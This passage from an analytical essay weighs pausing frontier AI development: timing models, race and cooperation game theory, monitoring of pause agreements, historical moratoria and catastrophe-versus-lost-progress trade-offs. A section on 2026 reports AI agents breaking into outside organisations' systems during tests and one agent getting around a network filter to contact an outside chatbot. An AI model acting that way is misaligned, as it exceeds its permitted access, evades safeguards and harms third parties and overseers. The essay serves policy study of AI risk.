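Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month (not a death rate), A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model. At the start of the takeoff, this is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

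A month of research at the usual rate removes about 8 percent of all later hazard but adds a month of exposure to a model that is not yet very dangerous. A one-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

The equations imply these values at later dates:

| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month's research (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Net value of a month |
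|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The net value turns negative at month 15.9. By month 16, the hazard still ahead has fallen by only a third, which leaves plenty for research to prevent. But the hazard of standing still has risen to 37 times its starting level, so another month with the current model does more harm than a month of research can prevent.

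### When to start the pause

A longer pause can also let the company move computing power from capability research to safety research. In the scenario, the company normally spends half of its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety. Moving the capability share to safety gives safety research 11 times as much computing power, although diminishing returns mean that knowledge grows only about 2.2 times as fast. If the company pauses this way for 12 months at the start of the takeoff and then resumes development at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

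Two things could make a later start better. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, and knowledge about early models may be of limited use for later ones. Gan tested both:

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still protects the final models | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
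|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

The best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2 only if research productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost, and even then an immediate pause is only three percentage points worse. Tripled productivity alone makes no difference because an immediate pause already removes about nine tenths of the later hazard. A later pause could remove little more and would leave the first months unprotected. When half of the knowledge is also lost, an immediate pause protects the final models less well, so better research has more to add. By month 9.2, a month of research gives later models about 39 percent more protection than a month at the start, and about 22 of those percentage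 points come from higher productivity alone.

A slower takeoff would make timing more important. If it lasted 36 months instead of 18, losing half of the knowledge would be enough to move the best starting time to month 21.3, though the gain over starting at once would be only about one percentage point. If productivity also tripled, the best starting time would be month 26.1 and the gain would be about six points.

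### If safety research achieves little

These figures are based on judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It also judged that a regime in which outside assessors limited each company's risk would reduce that chance to about 40 percent. Gan treated the regime as a 12-month pause at the start and chose the productivity of safety research, 0.086 a month, to reproduce the 40 percent. The model therefore can't be used to confirm that safety research is this productive.

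Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but that doesn't tell a government how productive it is now. The table applies the same equations to the 12-month pause at the start, keeping the risk at full speed at 75 percent:

| Productivity of safety research, relative to the estimate | Risk after the pause |
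|---|---|
| The same | 15% |
| Half | 38% |
| A quarter | 56% |
| Zero | 76% |

If the research achieved nothing, the pause would slightly raise the risk, because people would live with the existing models for another year. The same useless pause at month 15 would raise the risk to between 86 and 87 percent.

These results depend on the company resuming at its original pace. But its computing power might keep growing during the pause, and it might then use the extra chips to catch up. If so, Gan calculates that a useless 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the company would spend less time at each dangerous level of capability. A useless pause would raise the risk only if it began after month 12.8. This benefit depends on the assumption that a fast gain in capability is no more dangerous than a slow gain of the same size. If speed is dangerous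 in itself, catching up could do more harm than the pause prevented. Bostrom says one way a pause could backfire is that chips and algorithms keep improving while development is stopped, making progress explosive when it resumes.

Slowing down is a poor substitute for a pause if safety research doesn't work. In the scenario, a company could delay the end of the takeoff by a year by cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of its computing. If safety research is useless, this slowdown raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends more time at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones.

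Uncertainty about productivity also limits what a regulator can promise. Suppose it wants to keep the hazard below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and to delay no level of capability by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the combined ceiling, so S has to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. With all computing devoted to safety, S grows by at most 0.236 a month, so reaching that level takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the 18 of the takeoff plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as estimated, no policy can meet both limits. Gan describes one policy that meets both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the estimate. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original path a year late,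 with all spare computing still going to safety. Its customers would get no service until the takeoff ended, in month 30.

### Why the two models time the pause differently

Gan's best pause usually comes at the start of the takeoff, while Bostrom's comes when AGI is ready to launch, which is roughly the end of the takeoff in Gan's model. They disagree partly about when safety research works best. Bostrom expects its productivity to jump once AGI exists, while Gan's main scenario assumes that productivity stays constant and that early knowledge protects every later model in full. The scenario also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the danger continued afterwards, knowledge gained late would protect that period too, and late pauses would be more attractive.

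Neither model supports halting today. Gan's scenario begins in the month when AI fully automates coding, so a pause "at the start" may still be in the future. The disagreement is about what to do between that milestone and AGI.

Their larger difference is over the danger of a system that a company has built but not launched. In Bostrom's model this danger is zero, so a late pause costs only the lives lost to ordinary causes. In Gan's, it is the hazard of standing still, which is very high by month 17. Suppose that a safety windfall did arrive then, at the yearly rate of 90 percent used above, which corresponds to an m of about 0.19. The value of a month's pause would be

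0.19 × 0.66 − 0.183 ≈ −0.06,

so even research at that rate would not justify standing still with such a dangerous model. The pause would become worthwhile if the company could contain the model well enough to halve its hazard. For a month at that stage to be worth more than a month at the start of the takeoff, containment would have to remove about 95 percent of it.

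## Whether a later halt would be carried out

The third premise of the argument for waiting is that developers or governments would in fact stop. Under Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause before launching it, developers would have to stop when the reward for continuing is greatest.

Let s be the chance that clear evidence of a runaway leads to a halt that works. In the worked example, continuing was worth 90 − 100h, where h is the chance that a runaway causes catastrophe before the next decision. That assumed that a government which learned the truth in time would always stop development. If it fails to stop with probability 1 − s, continuing is worth

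90 − 100[h + (1 − h)(1 − s)].

If h is 2 percent, continuing is worth 88 when a later halt is certain and 39 when it has an even chance. The formula simplifies to −10 + 100(1 − h)s, where −10 is the value of continuing permanently and the second term is the value of being able to stop. The table compares continuing with the halts considered earlier, again with h at 2 percent.

| Halt available today | Value of halting now | Waiting is better if s is above |
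|---|---|---|
| Sure to reveal the state, and governments can lift it freely | 85.5 | 97% |
| Sure to reveal the state, with an even chance of becoming permanent | 42.8 | 54% |
| Sure to become permanent | 0 | 10% |

A government that can lift its halt freely should therefore wait only if it is almost certain that a later halt would happen.

These figures assume that a halt already in force would survive bad news, but the politics that could prevent a later halt could also end a present one. Suppose a freely liftable halt reveals the state, but after bad news it stays in force only with probability s. Halting now is then worth 85.5 − 100(1 − s), and it beats continuing only if h is above 4.5 percent divided by s. At s = 0.5 the break-even value is 9 percent, twice the value at s = 1. Doubt about future governments therefore favours halting now only if it is easier to keep a halt going than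 to start one. That seems likely at first, since inspectors would already be in place and companies would have moved staff to other work, but it may become less true as chips improve and the reward for breaking the halt grows.

Only the value of s in the runaway state matters, because nobody needs a halt in the benign state. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on an online forum, makes a similar point about human extinction. Some people argue that humanity should survive so that later generations can decide whether its future is worth having. The essay replies that people in the worst futures would be the least likely to have the power or the motive to stop. Likewise, the runaway state may be the one in which companies race hardest and governments depend most on AI. If s were 95 percent in the benign state and 30 percent in the runaway state, using the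 average of 88.5 percent would put the value of continuing at 77 instead of the correct 19.

The analogy is weaker over short periods. One reader of the essay replied that the argument from option value works best when the person keeping the option open is the one who will use it. A government that plans to decide again next month roughly meets that condition, but one that leaves the decision to its successors meets it much less well.

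### How rivals remove the value of delay

Real-options theory usually considers a single investor whose opportunity will still be there next year. In the factory example, building now was worth 550 and waiting a year was worth 750. Now suppose a rival might take the only site during that year. Waiting would still give the firm the same information, but the firm might be unable to use it. If the chance of losing the site is above about 27 percent, the firm should build now.

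Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this to two rivals who can each deploy AGI first. In the simplest version, the first to deploy pays a cost I and wins the whole prize, V, if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both rivals suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

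The loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever rival deploys, so each prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost of deploying is 10, the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth −130 and letting the rival do so is worth −200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, which is worth 0, but each rushes to deploy. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, the payoffs are −1,930 and −2,000, and the advantage of going first is still 70.

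Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which rivals deploy despite an expected loss. In the example, this range runs from 12.5 to 262.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, and up to 2,512.5 when that loss is 10,000.

This is discouraging for people who expect a small disaster to make the rivals more cautious. Such a warning might convince both rivals that a catastrophe would do more harm than they had thought, but the size of that harm, D, has no effect on the race. A warning could even speed up the race if each rival thinks its own system is safer. If a rival's system had only a 70 percent chance of being safe, the loss from letting it go first would rise from 200 to 300, and the advantage of deploying first would rise from 70 to 170. The paper's abstract says without qualification that warnings will fail, but its discussion says a severe warning could work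 if it led governments to impose liability or make the winner share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of the prize for the rivals to wait as long as their joint interest required.

The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival would deploy with probability ρ, holding back has an expected loss of 200ρ in the example, so deploying first is better only if ρ is above 65 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000, ρ has to be above 96.5 percent. A larger catastrophe is therefore a stronger deterrent for anyone who thinks a rival might show restraint. Tan assumes a race already under way in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage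 of moving first.

### When rivals can restrain each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, at any speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Danger arises only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

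If both firms slow down to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's restraint makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. These amounts determine whether the firms race or pace themselves:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- If it is between the two amounts, either mutual racing or mutual restraint can persist.
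- If it is above (1 − g)α, mutual restraint can persist but unconditional racing cannot.

For example, suppose α is 10 percent a year, β is 5 percent, g is one half and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The boundaries are then 2.5 and 5 percent a year. At a hazard of 4 percent, both firms would be better off if both paced themselves, but they could still get stuck in a race that neither can end by slowing down alone.

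Firms show more restraint here when the danger is greater, because a leader that slows down makes both firms safer, and its rival can see this and respond. In Tan's model, by contrast, a player that holds back only leaves its rival to create the same danger.

Whether firms hold back also depends on how far capability is ahead of safety. If the gap is small, the firms pause until safety research catches up. If it is large, the pause would last so long that they prefer to race despite the danger. Waiting could therefore destroy the option to halt that it is supposed to preserve, because firms might accept a halt today but reject one after another year of rapid development.

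Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm that secretly speeds up for L months gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is in the middle range and has a low enough ceiling, restraint lasts only if L is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten this lag by working inside the companies.

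However, detecting a rival's stop sooner does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of capability. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster. When each firm also suspects that the other might never stop, faster detection can tempt it to wait for the other to stop first, which can prevent an early stop. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

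Gan (2026) is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three equally advanced companies each choose a constant share of computing power for capability research. Each keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. If they race, they complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common speed chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut that chance to 6 percent. No company would keep a voluntary pledge to go at that speed, because each would gain by speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain restraint because they respond to each other over time and can threaten to resume racing, but Gan's companies can't make that threat because each chooses one constant speed.

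Economists also disagree about whether one company can lead by example. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work, a company that credibly commits to going more slowly should cause its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when three companies compete, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without winning. If it is worth less, they speed up. In his main example the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown by one company doesn't change its rivals' speed, and a large one makes them slow down by less than it did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do agree with Tan that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do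 them more harm than good. In their model, this happens once the market is large enough.

### An agreement that expires

In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading country and one six months behind agree to pause AI development but continue safety research, and the agreement can hold for a limited time. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other stays paused gets 3.2, but if the other detects this in time, both go back to racing and get 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent.

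Monitoring has to detect cheating before the follower could catch up with the paused leader. The time available shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. Detecting cheating in less time requires more intensive monitoring, and from month 18.9 the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

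The payoffs are assumptions. A 32 percent chance of detection still leaves a cheater with a 68 percent chance of success, so a government that could not tolerate a successful breakout would need much more monitoring. The example does suggest a reason not to wait too long. An agreement becomes harder to enforce as chips spread, because a follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

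### What developers did in 2026

The conduct of AI companies gives some evidence about s. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models improve. It dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Models of racing predict this behaviour, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits are meant to avoid broken promises of this kind.

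Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work after security incidents in the summer. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during faulty tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

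A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

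These pauses are evidence that warnings sometimes slow developers down. But each company was fixing failures in its own systems, which it had reason to do whatever its rivals did, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks. A halt in response to a runaway might require every developer to stop for years, including those whose own models had behaved well. The pauses are therefore much stronger evidence about the chance of a short halt at one company than about the chance of a long halt by every developer.

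Industry-wide commitments have so far not limited the speed of AI development. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, rather than for an immediate halt. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, even requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies use all the rest for capability research.

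### Building the capacity to halt

A government that doesn't want to halt AI development now but doubts that it could halt it later can take steps to make a later halt easier to carry out. It could keep a register of advanced chips, place evaluators inside companies, pass a law allowing it to stop training at short notice, and agree with other governments on what evidence would trigger a halt.

In the worked example with h at 2 percent, raising s from 50 to 90 percent raises the value of continuing from 39 to 78. A halt with an even chance of becoming permanent is worth 43, so a government should halt if s is 50 percent, but continue if it can cheaply raise s to 90 percent before the next decision.

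If development continues while the government builds this capacity, building it is still waiting. Suppose that h applies in every period of the work and that no halt is possible until the work is finished. Reaching an s of 90 percent is then better than halting now only if it takes no more than 26 periods when h is 2 percent, or 10 when h is 5 percent. If a takeoff is already under way, the government may not have that long.

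The same investment would make halting now more attractive too. Governments that could monitor chips and training runs could lift a halt in stages and check what each company did next. If this cut the chance of a permanent halt from 50 to 25 percent, the value of halting now would rise from 43 to 64. Both those who want to halt now and those who want to wait therefore have reason to fund inspectors, though they would still disagree about whether to halt now.

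Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both rivals are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint near the end, when the trailing rival sees that it is about to lose. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

A government may have the equipment and legal powers to enforce a halt but be unwilling to use them. If it has a 95 percent chance of being able to enforce a halt but only a 50 percent chance of ordering one, s is 47.5 percent. Better inspectors could raise s by at most 2.5 percentage points. Agreeing on a trigger in advance could raise it by more, since officials would have to justify ignoring the trigger. A short trial halt across all frontier companies would test both the inspectors and the government's willingness to use them, and would cost much less than a halt lasting years.

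## Permanent catastrophe against permanently lost progress

The argument for waiting also depends on its fourth premise, that a halt would cause an irreversible loss. People who make this argument may mean delayed benefits, deaths during the delay, or progress that never happens. Delayed benefits are mostly recoverable, but deaths are not, and progress is permanently lost only if the halt never ends.

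### Benefits that arrive late

A halt of a year need not set progress back by a year. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for 12 months at the start of an 18-month takeoff finishes it only 5.2 months late. Its computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it resumes research with more chips. If research capacity grows by a factor P during the pause and would have grown by a factor T during the takeoff, the delay at the end is

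ln[1 + (P − 1)/T] / g,

where g is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058. Capacity doubles in 12 months and grows 2.83 times in 18, so the delay is ln(1 + 1/2.83)/0.058, or 5.2 months.

Benefits due early in the takeoff make up less of the lost time. A system that would have arrived in month 6 comes about nine months late. Catching up also does little to shorten the delay from a long halt, because a company cannot make up more than the 18 months that the takeoff would have lasted. By the same formula, a ten-year halt delays the end of the takeoff by eight and a half years. Gan also assumes that computing power grows whatever rule is in force. If an agreement also stopped the growth in chips, a 12-month pause would cause the full 12 months of delay.

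### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million in a year and 27 million in 5.2 months. Advanced AI would not have saved all of them, since new treatments take time to test and distribute, but for anyone it would have saved, the delay is irreversible.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would take about 8.2 billion lives. A year's halt would lose 62 million lives even if AI would have saved everyone who died that year. Counting only people now alive, the halt is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

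Today's yearly death rate of 0.76 percent is much lower than the 2.5 percent in Bostrom's timing model. He chose 2.5 percent because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but most of those deaths will come late, when today's young people are old, so today's rate is the better guide for a short delay. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, using 0.76 percent in his formula lowers the level of risk at which launching becomes the better choice from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

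The best launch date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want a launch once its risk is below 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they should prefer to wait for as long as the risk keeps falling. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict, and thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

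### How earlier moratoria ended

The largest loss a halt could cause is the progress people would never make if the halt became permanent. Earlier restrictions on technology have ended in different ways.

In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of this work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued such rules in 1976 and later relaxed them. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a process for reviewing such experiments.

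Other restrictions lasted much longer. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 without passing a formal moratorium. It resumed approvals in 2004, mainly for imports, but few farmers outside Spain and Portugal grow such crops today. In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste permanently. Fifty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for this waste.

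The moratoria that ended were narrow, and they affected scientists who wanted to resume and could help write the conditions. California's ban also had a condition for ending it, which nobody has met. A halt that ends only when researchers have solved alignment could last for the same reason.

Four well-known cases can't show how likely a halt to AI is to become permanent. Other factors also affected the outcomes, such as the high cost of nuclear plants, and none of the four was a worldwide halt to a general-purpose technology. Two of the four restrictions lasted. Even if the cases were a random sample, that result would be consistent with any value of r, the chance that a halt becomes permanent, from about 7 to 93 percent. Across that range, if people were sure to learn the true state during the halt, the break-even value of h, the chance that a runaway causes catastrophe before the next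 decision, would range from 10 to 84 percent.

### Why a worldwide halt might last

The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic about the record in *This time is always different*. He writes that outside forces have sometimes unblocked a change, but that no committee with the power to delay a change until it seemed good has ever gone on to allow it. The DNA moratorium is a small counterexample. Hanson's point about outside forces is more worrying for AI. A country that bans a crop can see how its neighbours fare with it, but a worldwide halt to AI development would leave no such neighbours to learn from.

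Bostrom similarly argues that a tightly enforced international ban is more likely to become permanent than a pause by one leading company, which ends when a competitor catches up. Under such a ban, development could not continue anywhere. The wide coverage that makes a halt effective therefore also makes it harder to end. The company pauses of 2026, most of which lasted weeks, are a poor guide to how long a worldwide halt would last.

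Bostrom describes how a halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, they gain by waiting a few more decades. By then, others with the same reason to wait have replaced them. He also expects a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons to be easier to lift than one that comes from a mass movement against AI.

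*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* predicts that calls for regulation will grow stronger as AI improves, and might eventually include calls for an indefinite pause. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on an older debate, puts the chance that humanity halts AI indefinitely at more than 1 percent, and at less than 10 percent if AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades. These figures can't be used directly for r, because they also account for the chance that no halt ever starts. If the chance of a worldwide halt were 10 percent and the chance of an indefinite one 5 percent, r would be 50 percent. The commentary also quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who says people worried about extinction don't want humanity to give up AGI forever. He thinks halting for too long is a real risk, but a far smaller one than not halting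 for long enough.

An expiry date would lower r, since governments would have to agree to continue the halt rather than agree to end it. It would also make the halt more likely to end while the danger was still real.

### What people now alive could gain

Suppose that a halt did become permanent. To compare this loss with a catastrophe, Bostrom considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He uses the same life expectancies as in his timing model, 40 years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

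(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 percent. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

The threshold depends heavily on how much life AI would add and how much people value distant years. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If people valued each year 3 percent less than the year before, the 40 years would be worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, so the threshold would be 44 percent.

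The 97 percent figure also leaves out the option of launching later. Suppose that the risk today is 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. People would then live an average of 40 more years with no launch, 700 with an immediate launch, and 910 with a launch after about nine years. A person who cares only about life expectancy should therefore reject an immediate launch, even though it is far better than never launching. The 97 percent figure shows how bad a permanent halt would be for people now alive, but it is not an argument against a temporary halt.

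Critics object more to whose interests Bostrom counts. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier work helped to found the view that the far future matters most. Bostrom says he set aside an analysis that would include future people.

### How much more wealth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when a society should stop using an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. Stanford's business school, where he teaches, describes a version in which AI has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer, which economists measure with a number called γ.

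Suppose that each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent but puts 1 percent of the value of life at risk, and that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. Society should therefore stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

If γ is 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount to well-being however rich people already are. The value of a year of life then reaches ten times consumption only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a risk of about 4 percent. Jones reports the same contrast. In his models, gambles with a 1-in-3 chance of extinction are acceptable when γ is 1, but the best choice becomes quite conservative when γ is 2 or more.

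When γ is 2, well-being also has an upper limit. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life here from six units to only seven, so no amount of economic growth would justify a one-off risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. Jones says his findings hold even under explosive growth.

Estimates of γ do not settle the matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values from 0.7 to 2, a range it says comfortably includes the reasonable estimates. It also warns that γ describes how individuals trade current for future consumption, and may not describe how willing humanity is to risk extinction.

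Longer lives can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because extra years don't lose value the way extra spending does. If AI doubled people's remaining years without making them richer, accepting a one-off risk of up to 50 percent would raise the expected number of years, whatever γ is. Bostrom reports that the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises greatly when AI can reduce mortality. The gap between Bostrom's high threshold and Jones's low ones therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about AI's benefits. Greater wealth alone justifies a high risk only if γ is low, so the case for accepting one otherwise depends on AI extending life.

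### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's potential. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten million years.

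The argument assumes that the delay ends. If humanity never built advanced AI, and could not settle space or survive other dangers without it, a permanent halt would also lose most of the future. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which proposed the launch rule described earlier, found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, because other dangers keep accumulating while people wait.

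Some people also dispute how much would be lost if AI took over. Hanson regards AIs as humanity's descendants, expects them to inherit some human values, and does not expect them to kill their ancestors. Someone who valued an AI civilisation as highly as a human one would see a takeover as a smaller loss. But the future might still have no value if the AIs were not conscious or pursued worthless goals.

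Very large stakes can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* gives Bostrom's estimate as far more than 10²³ future lives. With 10²³ lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 12 trillion would count for as much as saving everyone now alive. Haggstrom wrote that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took an older argument of Bostrom's literally as a guide to policy, and he says this applies with even greater force to the 2026 paper.

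The size of the future does not by itself favour halting, because the same 10²³ lives are at stake if a halt becomes permanent and humanity never leaves Earth. The choice depends on the chances of a permanent catastrophe and of a permanent halt, and on how much of that future a world without advanced AI would keep.

### Earlier progress was irreversible too

Another objection is that people have always made irreversible changes. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies. It adds that earlier technologies of this importance also replaced the world people knew with a different one. Hanson, as quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, calls irreversible social change "quite common" and says that preventing it for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination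 than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Irreversibility alone is a weak reason for a halt, because it would also have justified stopping the Industrial Revolution. But a permanent loss of human control would leave people unable to correct their mistakes, whereas after adopting electricity they could still respond to fires with safety codes.

Hanson also argues that past warnings of huge losses give a reason to doubt the present one, and that blocking change has, on average, hurt the regions that did it. He reasonably asks for concrete reasons to think that AI is unusually dangerous, and his argument may justify a lower probability of the runaway state. However, humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone.

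### When each loss decides the choice

These views can be compared by the highest one-off risk of catastrophe, x, that each would accept rather than give up AI for good. In the worked example, x is 9 percent. If a halt is sure to reveal the true state and its delay costs nothing, the break-even formula becomes

h > r × [(1 − p)/p] × [x/(1 − x)],

where p is the probability of the runaway state. The table shows the break-even value of h when p is 10 percent. "Never" means that continuing is better even if a runaway is certain to cause catastrophe before the next decision.

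| What counts | Highest one-off risk accepted (x) | Break-even h if r = 1% | If r = 10% | If r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations, if a permanent halt loses 1% of the future's value | 1% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| The worked example | 9% | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |
| Unlimited wealth, with γ = 2 | 14% | 1.5% | 15% | 75% |
| 20 more years for people now alive | 33% | 4.5% | 45% | Never |
| 1,400 years for people now alive, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 7.1% | 71% | Never |
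| 1,400 years for people now alive, not discounted | 97% | Never | Never | Never |
| Future generations, if a permanent halt loses 99% of the future's value | 99% | Never | Never | Never |

In the top row, catastrophe is by far the more important irreversible loss. If h is above 4.5 percent, the value of information favours halting even when the halt has a 50 percent chance of becoming permanent. In the bottom two rows, permanently lost progress is the more important loss, and halting can be better only if r is below about 0.3 percent for people now alive, or 0.1 percent for future generations. In between, neither loss dominates, so the choice requires estimates of both h and r.

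The top and bottom rows are based on the same ethics and differ only on whether humanity could have a good long-run future without advanced AI, which is mostly a factual question. So giving weight to future generations does not settle whether to halt, although people often assume it does.

If Hanson's argument lowered p, the probability of the runaway state, from 10 to 1 percent, every break-even value would be 11 times as high. At a p of 10 percent, someone who accepts risks of up to 97 percent would continue without better evidence, and learning the true state in time would add only about four years to their expected gain of 1,220 years.

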